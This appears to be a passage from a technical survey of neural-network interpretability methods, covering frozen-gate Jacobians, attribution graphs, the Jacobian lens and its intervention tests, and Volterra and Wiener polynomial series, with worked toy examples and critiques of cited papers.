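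In a ReLU network, freezing the gates at an input gives the network's linear piece there, because a ReLU multiplies its input by a gate of 0 or 1 that is also its slope. For the toy network $g$ at (1, 1), this map has weights of (0, 0) and a constant of 1. With smooth gates, the frozen factor differs from the slope.

Normalisation shows how much the frozen map and the ordinary Jacobian can differ. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the normalised vector at (0.85, 1.13), so the derivative in that direction is zero. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian of this step by its input therefore gives (0, 0), while the frozen map, which divides by 3.54, gives the correct output. But the frozen map would also double the output when the input doubles, although the true output stays the same. Consistent with this example, Golden found that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian of a whole language model by the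 embeddings gives a result far from the actual output.

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest being Qwen 3 14B, and several others. In these models, the detached Jacobian reproduced the final vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, using numbers stored to about 16 digits. The paper describes this tolerance as about 50 times the computer's rounding unit, but it is about 450 times. The algebra guarantees the match, so the small error confirms that the code is correct but isn't evidence that the map is a good explanation.

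An exact map can also be hard to read. In Llama 3.2 3B, each input token's matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, so the map for an eight-token prompt has about 75 million coefficients. The explanation for a single next token can be much shorter. Multiplying $y$ by that token's row of the unembedding matrix gives its score as a sum of one contribution per input token.

### A test on a single gated unit

The Swish function $h(x) = x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)$ is simple enough to compare the two kinds of map by hand. At $x = 1$, the gate is 0.731, so the frozen map is $0.731x$. The derivative is larger, at 0.928, because raising $x$ also opens the gate further:

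$$h'(x) = \text{sigmoid}(x) + x\cdot\text{sigmoid}'(x) = 0.731 + 0.197$$

| $x$ | $h(x)$ | Frozen map from $x = 1$ | Tangent from $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

At $x = 1.1$, the frozen map is off by about 0.021 and the tangent by only 0.0015. The tangent's error shrinks with the square of the step, but the frozen map's error shrinks only in proportion to the step, so the frozen map misses about a fifth of the change however small the step is. It can also get the direction wrong. At $x = -2$, the gate is 0.119 but the derivative is −0.091, so the output falls as $x$ increases, while the frozen map predicts a rise.

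The first row of the table shows that the frozen map is exact at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, because it is the straight line from the origin to the current point. Its slope is the average derivative between 0 and 1, which integrated gradients would also use with a baseline of zero. So for a single unit, the frozen map gives a contribution measured from zero, while the tangent gives a sensitivity.

A frozen map can therefore predict a large change better than the derivative does. For a patch that changes $x$ from 1 to 0, the frozen map gives the correct change of −0.731, while the derivative gives −0.928. This may partly explain why *RelP* predicted the effects of patches in GPT-2 Large much better than the plain gradient did, since layer-wise relevance propagation also commonly treats normalising factors as constants.

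Golden states that the detached Jacobian reproduces the output only at the input for which it was computed, and expects the matrices to be extremely different even a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens, never points in between. But people who ask for an explanation often want to know what would happen if a token were different or missing, which is a large change to the input.

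Suppose attention gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens, each with a value of 1. The output is 1, and the frozen map attributes 0.9 of it to the first token. If the first token is deleted, the softmax gives the second a weight of 1, so the output is still 1, whereas the frozen map predicts 0.1. As with $g$ at (1, 1), either token alone is enough to produce the output, and a correct breakdown of the output doesn't show this.

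### Many maps are exact at one input

For one number, the frozen factor has to be $h(x)/x$. With two or more inputs there is a choice, even for a simple product. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), where the output is 6:

- Freezing $x_1$ gives the map $2x_2$, which credits everything to the second input.
- Freezing $x_2$ gives the map $3x_1$, which credits everything to the first.
- Averaging the two maps gives $1.5x_1 + x_2$, which credits 3 to each.

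All three are exact at (2, 3). The gradient, (3, 2), gives 12 when multiplied by the input, because it counts the product once for each factor. SwiGLU is a product of this kind, so treating one of its factors as the gate and the other as the signal is a convention. Holding the attention weights constant while the mixed vectors vary is also a convention. It seems natural because the weights look like routing and the vectors look like content, but the weights also depend on the tokens, and in some tasks most of the interesting computation may be in the weights.

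In fact, any function has an exact linear map at any nonzero input. If $y$ is the output at $x$, the matrix

$$A = \frac{y\,x^{T}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

satisfies $Ax = y$, whatever the function is and however it computes $y$. This matrix contains no information beyond the input and the output. Exactness at one point is therefore a very weak requirement, and the case for the detached Jacobian has to rest on its choice of factors, which follows the model's architecture. What it explains is how the embeddings add up to the output once the model has set its gates and attention weights. It doesn't explain how the prompt led to those settings.

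### Low rank and steering

To summarise the matrices, Golden uses the singular value decomposition. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which measures how much of one input direction is present and writes a proportional amount of one output direction. The singular values $s_i$ are the strengths of these parts. Golden then computes the stable rank,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_{\max}^2}$$

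which is 1 if a single part does everything. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. Stable rank somewhat favors this conclusion, because squaring the singular values makes the small ones contribute very little. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.3 has a stable rank of 1.09, although its rank is 101. The rank also depends on which factors one freezes. For every function, the matrix $yx^{T}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps the input $x$ to the output $y$ and has rank 1, so a low rank at one input can't by itself show that the model's computation is simple.

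The leading directions are at least partly readable. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden matched each direction to the nearest tokens. The output directions corresponded to plausible next words, such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with others that had no clear connection to it. In a similar analysis of separate layers of Qwen 3 14B, the early layers were unintelligible, but words about bridges and roads were clear by layer 25.

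Golden also used the matrices to steer models. The detached Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate", taken at a middle layer, multiplies the embeddings of a new prompt, and the result partly replaces the model's own activation there:

$$\lambda\,h(x_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\,J^{+}(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}}$$

Here $h$ is the normal activation and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma 3 12B generated text about a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". The paper gives one example for each of three models and calls them pilot results.

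Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic representations. But a matrix dominated by one part produces output in nearly the same direction whatever it multiplies. To that extent, steering with the matrix is much like adding a fixed "Golden Gate" vector, a well-known technique that needs no linear map. Comparing the two would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

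### Attribution graphs

A map from the embeddings straight to the output leaves out all the intermediate steps. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, freeze some of the same factors but keep these steps visible (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

They first train a substitute for the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The substitute consists of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of these correspond to recognisable concepts. For the prompt they want to explain, they fix the attention weights and normalising factors at the values the original model computed. They also add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original block's, so that the whole still reproduces the model's output.

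With attention and normalisation fixed, the total input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus terms for the embeddings, the errors and a constant. Each term becomes an arrow in a diagram called an attribution graph. Suppose an earlier feature has an activation of 2, attention passes it on with a weight of 0.5, and the later feature's input rises by 0.6 for each unit passed on. The arrow between them has strength $2\times0.5\times0.6 = 0.6$. Following the strong arrows backwards from the predicted token gives a hypothesis about how the model arrived at it.

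The arrows describe effects on a feature's total input, but the feature's activation depends nonlinearly on that input. Suppose a feature's activation equals its input when the input exceeds 1 and is 0 otherwise. If it receives 0.6 from one source and 0.7 from another, its activation is 1.3. Removing the first source lowers the input by 0.6, as the arrow indicates, but the remaining 0.7 is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0. Researchers therefore have to test a graph by intervening in the original model.

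The graph also can't explain the attention weights, because the method takes them as given. If a model answers a question by finding the right earlier word and copying it, the graph shows the copying but not how the model found the word. The error terms also stand for computation that the features don't capture, so the graph explains less when more of the output comes from them.

### From one input to an average

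Each map described so far applies to a single prompt. Averaging the maps for several prompts can give one map that works for all of them, provided that the model processes those prompts similarly enough.

Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried this for one factual relation at a time. For "plays the instrument", they looked for a linear map from the model's vector for a person to its vector for an instrument. They computed the ordinary Jacobian between the two for a few examples, averaged these matrices, and added a constant. The resulting map can be applied to people who weren't among the examples, and it gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis. Averaging makes sense because the model uses the person's vector in the same way in all the examples.

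### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average over nearly everything. Their Jacobian lens is meant to show which words an activation in the middle of a model generally disposes the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. For each layer, they compute the matrix

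$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts that resemble the text on which language models train, all positions $t$ in each prompt, and for each of these the current and all later positions $t'$. To inspect an activation $h_\ell$, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own last steps:

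$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring words.

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to isolate an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes this tendency with how the model uses the activation in that particular prompt. They report similar results when they hold the attention weights constant while computing the Jacobians, or count only effects at the current position.

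The lens multiplies the Jacobian by the whole of $h_\ell$, although a derivative predicts the effect of a small change to $h_\ell$. This makes the lens an averaged form of gradient times input, with a vector of zeros as the reference value.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. It works well in late layers, but earlier layers represent information in a different form. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replaced it. On this one prompt, the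 Jacobian lens showed the intermediate step, identifying the animal, that it is supposed to reveal.

Another example is the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. As Gurnee and colleagues went through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5, 21 came to the top of the list first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

### Testing the lens by intervention

A suggestive list of words doesn't establish that the model uses those concepts, so Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations and observed the output. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. To replace "spider" with "ant", they wrote part of the activation as a weighted sum of the spider and ant directions and swapped the two coefficients, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

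This changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the exchange produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the spider direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two interventions worked. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer.

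They also tested whether the same exchange works for different questions. Replacing France with China correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test of sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them doesn't line up with the directions for the number tokens. Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens before the exchange.

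Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens directions with the rest of the activation. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that imply it, which gave a representation that didn't depend on the lens. They then split this representation into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically held only 10–15% of the variance, but exchanging it redirected the answer in 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. Some advantage was expected because the method selects directions by their effect on the output. But the selection uses their average effect over unrelated text, so their strong effect on these particular questions is still informative.

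A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often for both kinds of task. The lens can therefore suggest which concepts are present, but we need an intervention to find out whether the model relies on one for a particular output.

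### Early layers and other limits

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say this may be because those layers don't yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or because they contain them in a form that the lens can't pick up.

To get evidence that doesn't depend on the lens, they mixed the embeddings of two country names and gave the result to the model. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This suggests that something in the model changes at around the depth where the lens becomes readable, though earlier layers could still contain concepts the lens misses.

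Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it has directions only for concepts that correspond to a single token, but many important concepts need several. The roughly 25 lens directions that are typically active at once account for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. The lens therefore misses most of what the model represents, including much of the information about syntax.

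### What survives the averaging

A later mathematical analysis examines the averaging itself. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. Suppose a model has two contexts, equally common, with the Jacobians

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{whose average is}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

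The output responds at full strength to both inputs in each context, but the second input has no effect in the average Jacobian because its effects in the two contexts cancel. Ostrow and colleagues compared the singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the average in four open language models and found that the average was unlike the individual ones.

They then work out which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of its effect through the lens is a product of three factors:

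$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of the response that remains after averaging over later positions, so it is high when the response changes little from token to token. The context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over prompts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, the second input has a magnitude of 1 and a context coherence of 0.

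The lens therefore gives more weight to information with a strong, lasting and consistent effect, such as a document's topic, and less to information that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, or whose effect depends heavily on context. The product doesn't include the variance along a direction, so lens directions can have large effects while accounting for little of the variance.

This is consistent with the lens's stated purpose, which is to find general tendencies, but it limits what a researcher can conclude when a concept fails to appear. The model may still be using the concept in a way that varies between prompts. This may also explain why the early layers are noisy. An early activation still has to pass through most of the network, so its effects probably depend more on the context and cancel more in the average. Ostrow and colleagues don't test this explanation.

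They also object to interpreting the lens as a best linear fit. By Stein's lemma, an average derivative over Gaussian inputs equals the slope of the best linear fit (and the first-order kernel of a Wiener series), and Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens on this basis. But the activations of language models are far from Gaussian, and a few of their values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The lemma therefore doesn't justify the interpretation, though the objection leaves open how much the lens and the best linear fit differ in practice. In Keshishian and colleagues' networks, for instance, the average map was close to the fitted linear one even though speech isn't Gaussian either.

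Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on small two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. They controlled the three factors by setting how long each variable kept its value, how fast it rotated through its possible values, and how often the context reversed its meaning. When the variables differed only in persistence, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. For rotation, the order was correct in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The results for context were noisier, and the variable that should have had no context coherence had a good deal of it.

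The theory also suggests other lenses. Weighting the later positions by a wave $e^{-i\omega\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of tokens between the two positions, picks out effects that vary at the frequency $\omega$ instead of those that stay constant. In the toy models, changing $\omega$ revealed variables that rotated at different speeds. In a language model, this lens might reveal some of the fast-changing syntactic information that the original averages away, but Ostrow and colleagues have tried it only on toy models.

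## Volterra and Wiener series: one polynomial for all inputs

Averaging the Jacobians of many inputs gives one linear map for all of them but loses the differences between the Jacobians. A Volterra series also covers all inputs with one formula, but it keeps some of these differences by adding products of an input's components to their weighted sum. It comes from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of unknown systems from their measured inputs and outputs.

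### The series and its kernels

Let $x(t)$ be a signal, such as a sound, and let $y(t)$ be the output of a system that responds to the signal's past as well as its present value. To second order, the Volterra series is

$$y(t) = h_0 + \sum_{\tau} h_1(\tau)\,x(t-\tau) + \sum_{\tau_1,\tau_2} h_2(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,x(t-\tau_1)\,x(t-\tau_2) + \dots$$

where each $\tau$ is a delay. The zeroth-order kernel $h_0$ is the output when the input is zero. In a linear system, the first-order kernel $h_1$ is the extra output that follows a single click of size 1. In a second-order system, a click of size $a$ gives an output of $h_0 + a\,h_1(t) + a^2h_2(t,t)$ at a time $t$ after the click, so doubling the click doesn't simply double the response. The values of $h_2$ at two different delays describe what two clicks do together beyond the sum of their separate effects. The kernels are the same at every moment,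 so the series only suits systems that don't change over time.

For a plain list of inputs, such as the pixels of an image, the series is

$$f(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i\,x_i + \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,x_ix_j + \dots$$

The two forms are equivalent if the system's memory is finite, because the last $T$ values of a signal are a list of $T$ inputs. One can always choose $h_{ij} = h_{ji}$, since $x_ix_j$ and $x_jx_i$ are the same product.

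In the second-order series, the slope for input $i$ is $h_i + 2\sum_j h_{ij}x_j$, which varies with the other inputs, so the series has a different tangent at each input.

### Convergent, approximate and orthogonal series

People use the name "Volterra series" for three different objects, and a claim that is true of one is often false of another.

In the strictest sense, it is a convergent power series: within some range of inputs, adding terms brings the sum as close as one likes to the true output. The range can be small. For the sigmoid function, the power series around zero begins

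$$\text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac12 + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48} + \frac{x^5}{480} - \dots$$

At $x = 1$, these four terms give 0.7313, and the true value is 0.7311. At $x = 4$, they give 2.3, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. More terms don't help, because the series converges only when $x$ is between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. A ReLU has no power series around zero, because it has a kink there.

A weaker claim, which applies to far more systems, is that some polynomial approximates the system on a bounded set of inputs. When the input is a finite list of numbers, this follows from Weierstrass's theorem, which says that a polynomial can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set to within any tolerance. Boyd and Chua (1985) proved a counterpart for signals that are bounded and don't change too fast. *Toward Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective*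 (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) relies on this result. Boyd and Chua's theorem requires the system to have fading memory, which means that two inputs with similar recent pasts give similar outputs, however much they differed long ago. A smoke alarm that sounds until someone resets it doesn't have fading memory. Even when the theorem applies, a tighter tolerance may require a polynomial with quite different coefficients, including those of the low-order terms.

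The third object is Norbert Wiener's series, which rearranges the polynomial so that its terms are uncorrelated under a chosen input distribution. For independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the first three terms are

$$G_0 = k_0, \qquad G_1 = \sum_i k_i\,x_i, \qquad G_2 = \sum_{i,j} k_{ij}\,x_ix_j - \sigma^2\sum_i k_{ii}.$$

The last part of $G_2$ makes its average zero. Because the terms are uncorrelated, adding a higher-order term leaves the lower ones unchanged, and stopping at any order gives the polynomial of that order with the smallest mean squared error. For Gaussian inputs, this error shrinks to zero as the order grows, as long as the output has finite variance, even if the function has jumps. But the mean is taken over the input distribution, so the error can stay large at rare inputs.

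Wiener and Volterra kernels of the same order can differ. As a Volterra series, the function $x^3$ has a single term, of third order. As a Wiener series it is

$$x^3 = 3\sigma^2x + (x^3 - 3\sigma^2x),$$

with a first-order kernel of $3\sigma^2$, because a straight line fitted to a cubic has a positive slope. *Reverse correlation* equates the constant and linear Wiener terms with the Volterra ones, but this example shows that they aren't the same in general.

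### How far it is "a Taylor series with memory"

Textbooks and tutorials often introduce the Volterra series as a Taylor series with memory, which is correct for a convergent power series. A function has only one power series around a given point, so for a system without memory the Volterra kernels are the Taylor coefficients. The kernel $h_i$ is the first derivative at the origin, and $h_{ij}$ is half the second derivative.

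The description is wrong for the other two objects, whose coefficients depend on the function's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. *Reverse correlation* illustrates this with the function $\exp(-1/x^2)$ and states that its derivatives are zero everywhere. They are all zero only at the origin, where the function is defined as 0; at $x = 1$ the slope is 0.74. The argument still holds, because the Taylor series around 0 uses only the derivatives at the origin. That series is zero for every $x$, although the function isn't. Fitting a polynomial to the function over an interval works much better. Between −1 and 1, the least-squares quadratic is $-0.037 + 0.377x^2$, which stays within 0.041 of the function, whose values range from 0 to 0.37.

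With Gaussian inputs, the Wiener series does have a close relationship to the Taylor series. Repeating the integration by parts behind Stein's lemma gives

$$k_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad k_{ij} = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right],$$

and so on for higher orders. The kernels are Taylor coefficients with each derivative averaged over the input distribution. If the function is smooth and the distribution narrows around its centre, they approach the ordinary Taylor coefficients there.

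### Estimating the kernels

When Wiener proposed his series in 1958, its great advantage was that an experimenter could measure the kernels one at a time with Gaussian noise:

1. Average the output to get $k_0$, and subtract it from the output.
2. Multiply what remains by each input, average, and divide by $\sigma^2$ to get $k_i$. This step is reverse correlation.
3. Subtract the linear prediction, leaving a remainder $r$, and average its products with pairs of inputs:

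$$k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^4N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\,x_{n,i}\,x_{n,j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples. The procedure needs only running totals, which suited the equipment of the time. It depends on the inputs being independent and Gaussian, because different products of such inputs are uncorrelated once one subtracts the lower-order terms.

Regression doesn't need this property. Each product $x_ix_j$ becomes an extra column in the data, and ordinary least squares finds all the coefficients together. This works for natural images or speech as well as for noise, but takes more computation because the coefficients depend on one another.

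Franz and Schölkopf (2006) connected the series to polynomial kernel regression, which avoids listing the products at all. The method rests on the fact that $(1 + x\cdot x')^2$, when multiplied out, contains every product of up to two inputs. Computing it takes only one weighted sum and one squaring. The regression then has one unknown per data point instead of one per coefficient, so high orders become affordable when the dataset is small. (Statisticians also call the function $(1 + x\cdot x')^2$ a kernel, but it isn't a Volterra kernel.)

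### The toy network as a Wiener series

The toy network $g$ depends only on the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$. If the two inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, then $s$ has mean 0 and variance 2. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, give the average output of a ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

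where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution. The first unit of $g$ has $\mu = 0$ and the second has $\mu = -1$, both with $\sigma = \sqrt2$. Their averages are 0.564 and 0.200, so $k_0$ is 0.365 before rounding the averages.

As with the line fitted to $g$ earlier, the first-order kernel is the probability that a sample lands where $s$ is between 0 and 1, which is 0.260 here. For the second-order kernel, the slope of $g$ jumps up by 1 at $s = 0$ and down by 1 at $s = 1$. The average second derivative is therefore the density of $s$ at 0 minus its density at 1, which is 0.282 − 0.220 = 0.062, and the kernel is half of this. The series to second order is

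$$0.365 + 0.260\,(x_1 + x_2) + 0.031\,\big((x_1+x_2)^2 - 2\big)$$

The third-order term, worked out in the same way, is $-0.018\,(s^3 - 6s)$. The table compares the series with $g$ at four inputs.

| Input | $g$ | To first order | To second order | To third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 1.93 | 2.99 | −0.31 |
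| Share of variance ($R^2$) | | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Each extra order improves the average fit, but the predictions at (3, 3) are useless, and the second- and third-order predictions there are worse than the first-order one. These errors hardly affect $R^2$ because inputs as extreme as (3, 3) are very rare under this distribution. By contrast, the exact linear piece at (1, 1) still gives the correct output of 1 at (3, 3).

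A series can also predict the output well but the slope poorly. At (1, 1), the second-order series' output is off by only 0.05, but its slope with respect to each input is 0.385 instead of zero.

### Why the kernels change with the inputs

The Wiener series of $g$ is different for inputs with a different spread, although the network is the same. The table gives the kernels for independent Gaussian inputs centred on the origin:

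| Standard deviation of each input | $k_0$ | $k_1$ (for each input) | $k_2$ (for each pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.257 | 0.421 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.260 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

Moving the centre has a similar effect. For inputs centred on (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 1, the first-order kernel is 0.161, the same as the slope of the line fitted there earlier.

Such changes have two causes. First, the rearrangement into uncorrelated terms depends on the input distribution. This affects even a system that is exactly a polynomial, as the kernel $3\sigma^2$ for $x^3$ shows. The system's Volterra kernels stay the same, though, and a regression of high enough order recovers them from any sufficiently varied inputs. Second, a system like $g$ that isn't a polynomial has different best-fitting polynomials for different sets of inputs, so it has no fixed set of kernels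 to recover.

A Wiener series gives a prediction for every input, but it is accurate mainly where the chosen distribution puts most of its weight. Like a local surrogate, it therefore has a neighbourhood, though usually a much larger one.

### The number of coefficients

With $d$ inputs, the number of different products of $n$ inputs, allowing repeats, is $\binom{d+n-1}{n}$. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, this gives:

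| Order | Coefficients for 784 pixels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 307,720 |
| 3 | 80,622,640 |
| 4 | 15,862,504,420 |

These counts are for one output, and MNIST images are tiny. The colour image from the beginning, with its 30,000 numbers, would need about 450 million second-order coefficients.

Finding the coefficients takes even more memory than storing them. Belrose and Rigg point out that fitting a general least-squares quadratic for MNIST requires the covariances between all pairs of the 307,720 products. That is about 95 billion numbers, or nearly 380 gigabytes at four bytes each, which is too much for an H100, a high-end graphics card. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the number of pixels, so doubling the pixels multiplies it by 64. Belrose and Rigg consider quadratics the highest-order polynomials that one can feasibly compute analytically for networks with tens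 of thousands of inputs.

### Reading the kernels from the weights

If the system is a trained network, its weights are known, and noise experiments may be unnecessary. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_m c_m\,\phi(w_m\cdot x + b_m),$$

and approximate the nonlinear function of unit $m$ by a polynomial $a_{m0} + a_{m1}s + a_{m2}s^2 + \dots$ in the weighted sum $s = w_m\cdot x$. Substituting the polynomials and collecting terms gives the kernels:

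$$h_i = \sum_m c_m\,a_{m1}\,w_{mi}, \qquad h_{ij} = \sum_m c_m\,a_{m2}\,w_{mi}\,w_{mj}$$

Wray and Green (1994) showed that a class of feedforward networks is equivalent to a Volterra series with finite memory. The practical difficulty is finding polynomials that stay accurate over the range of sums that occur in use.

In *Volterra Series for Analyzing MLP Based Phoneme Posterior Estimator*, Pinto, Sivaram and colleagues applied this approach to a network for recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The network had 442 inputs, which gave the sound energy in 26 frequency bands over 170 milliseconds, followed by 1,000 hidden sigmoid units and 39 outputs, one per phoneme. Pinto and colleagues recorded the range of sums that each hidden unit received on held-out speech, then fitted a cubic polynomial to the sigmoid over that range, leaving out the most extreme 5%.

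The first-order kernels are easy to interpret because each one is a picture of weights over frequency and time. The kernel for the vowel in "beat" emphasises frequencies of 200–300 Hz, and the kernel for the vowel in "bet" emphasises 400–500 Hz. These bands match the lowest resonance of the vocal tract for each vowel. The kernels for "s" and "z" both emphasise high frequencies, but the "s" kernel also responds to a lack of energy at low frequencies, where the vocal cords produce energy in "z".

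But the series was much less accurate than the network. It identified 38.2% of phonemes correctly with only the linear terms and 43.7% with the quadratic terms added, compared with 77.9% for the network. So although the kernels look sensible, they can't account for most of what makes the network accurate.

Two details of the method may have made the result worse than necessary. First, if each unit falls outside its fitted range 5% of the time, an average of 50 of the 1,000 units do so per input, and a cubic can be very inaccurate there. Second, Pinto and colleagues seem to have taken the linear terms from the cubic fit without refitting them, and these needn't form the best linear model. In $g$, for example, each $x_i$ has a total coefficient of 0.37 in the third-order series but a slope of 0.26 in the best linear model.

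### Volterra series for deeper networks

In a deep network, the orders of the layers' polynomials multiply. If one layer computes a polynomial of order 3 and the next applies another polynomial of order 3 to the result, the combination has order 9, and four such layers give order 81. Li and colleagues prove this for convolutional networks and give formulas for combining the kernels of successive layers.

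Li and colleagues conclude that most convolutional networks can be written as a Volterra series. Their derivation uses Taylor expansions of the nonlinear functions, so it holds only where these converge. (They replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation.) Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, and normalisation both lead to kernels that depend on the input. The series is then no longer one polynomial for all inputs, and they leave this case to future work.

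Their numerical tests are also rather easy. They compared a small network with a fifth-order series and found a total error of 0.0000006 over the output. But they scaled each signal of 64 numbers to a length of 1, so a typical value is about 0.125, as is a typical sum entering a sigmoid. At that size, the linear term of the sigmoid's series is over 700 times as large as the cubic term. The test confirms the algebra, but the network is almost linear on these inputs.

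Li and colleagues also estimate the zeroth- and first-order kernels without access to the weights, by training a single convolutional layer to imitate the network's outputs. For a network with two convolutional layers, the estimated constant was −0.41030, compared with −0.41024 computed from the weights, and the first-order kernels were also almost identical. Because this method is a regression, it estimates the best linear fit over the training inputs. The fit agrees with the Volterra kernel here because the inputs are so small.

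In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used a digit classifier with sigmoid units and 98.3% accuracy. They imitated only its first six layers, because a linear model of the whole network fitted badly. Changes to an image based on the ten estimated kernels altered the classifier's prediction more often than changes based on two random kernels. However, the test used only twelve images, and the changes spanned 55% of the range of pixel values, although Li and colleagues call them visually imperceptible.

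In *NN2Poly*, Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021) go through a fully connected network layer by layer and expand each nonlinear function around zero. They discard all terms above a chosen order, because the polynomial's order would otherwise keep growing. Taylor expansions are accurate only over a limited range, so Morala and colleagues also scale the inputs to between −1 and 1 and train the network so that the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias add up to 1. With tanh units, whose outputs also lie between −1 and 1, every weighted sum in the hidden layers then stays within that range.

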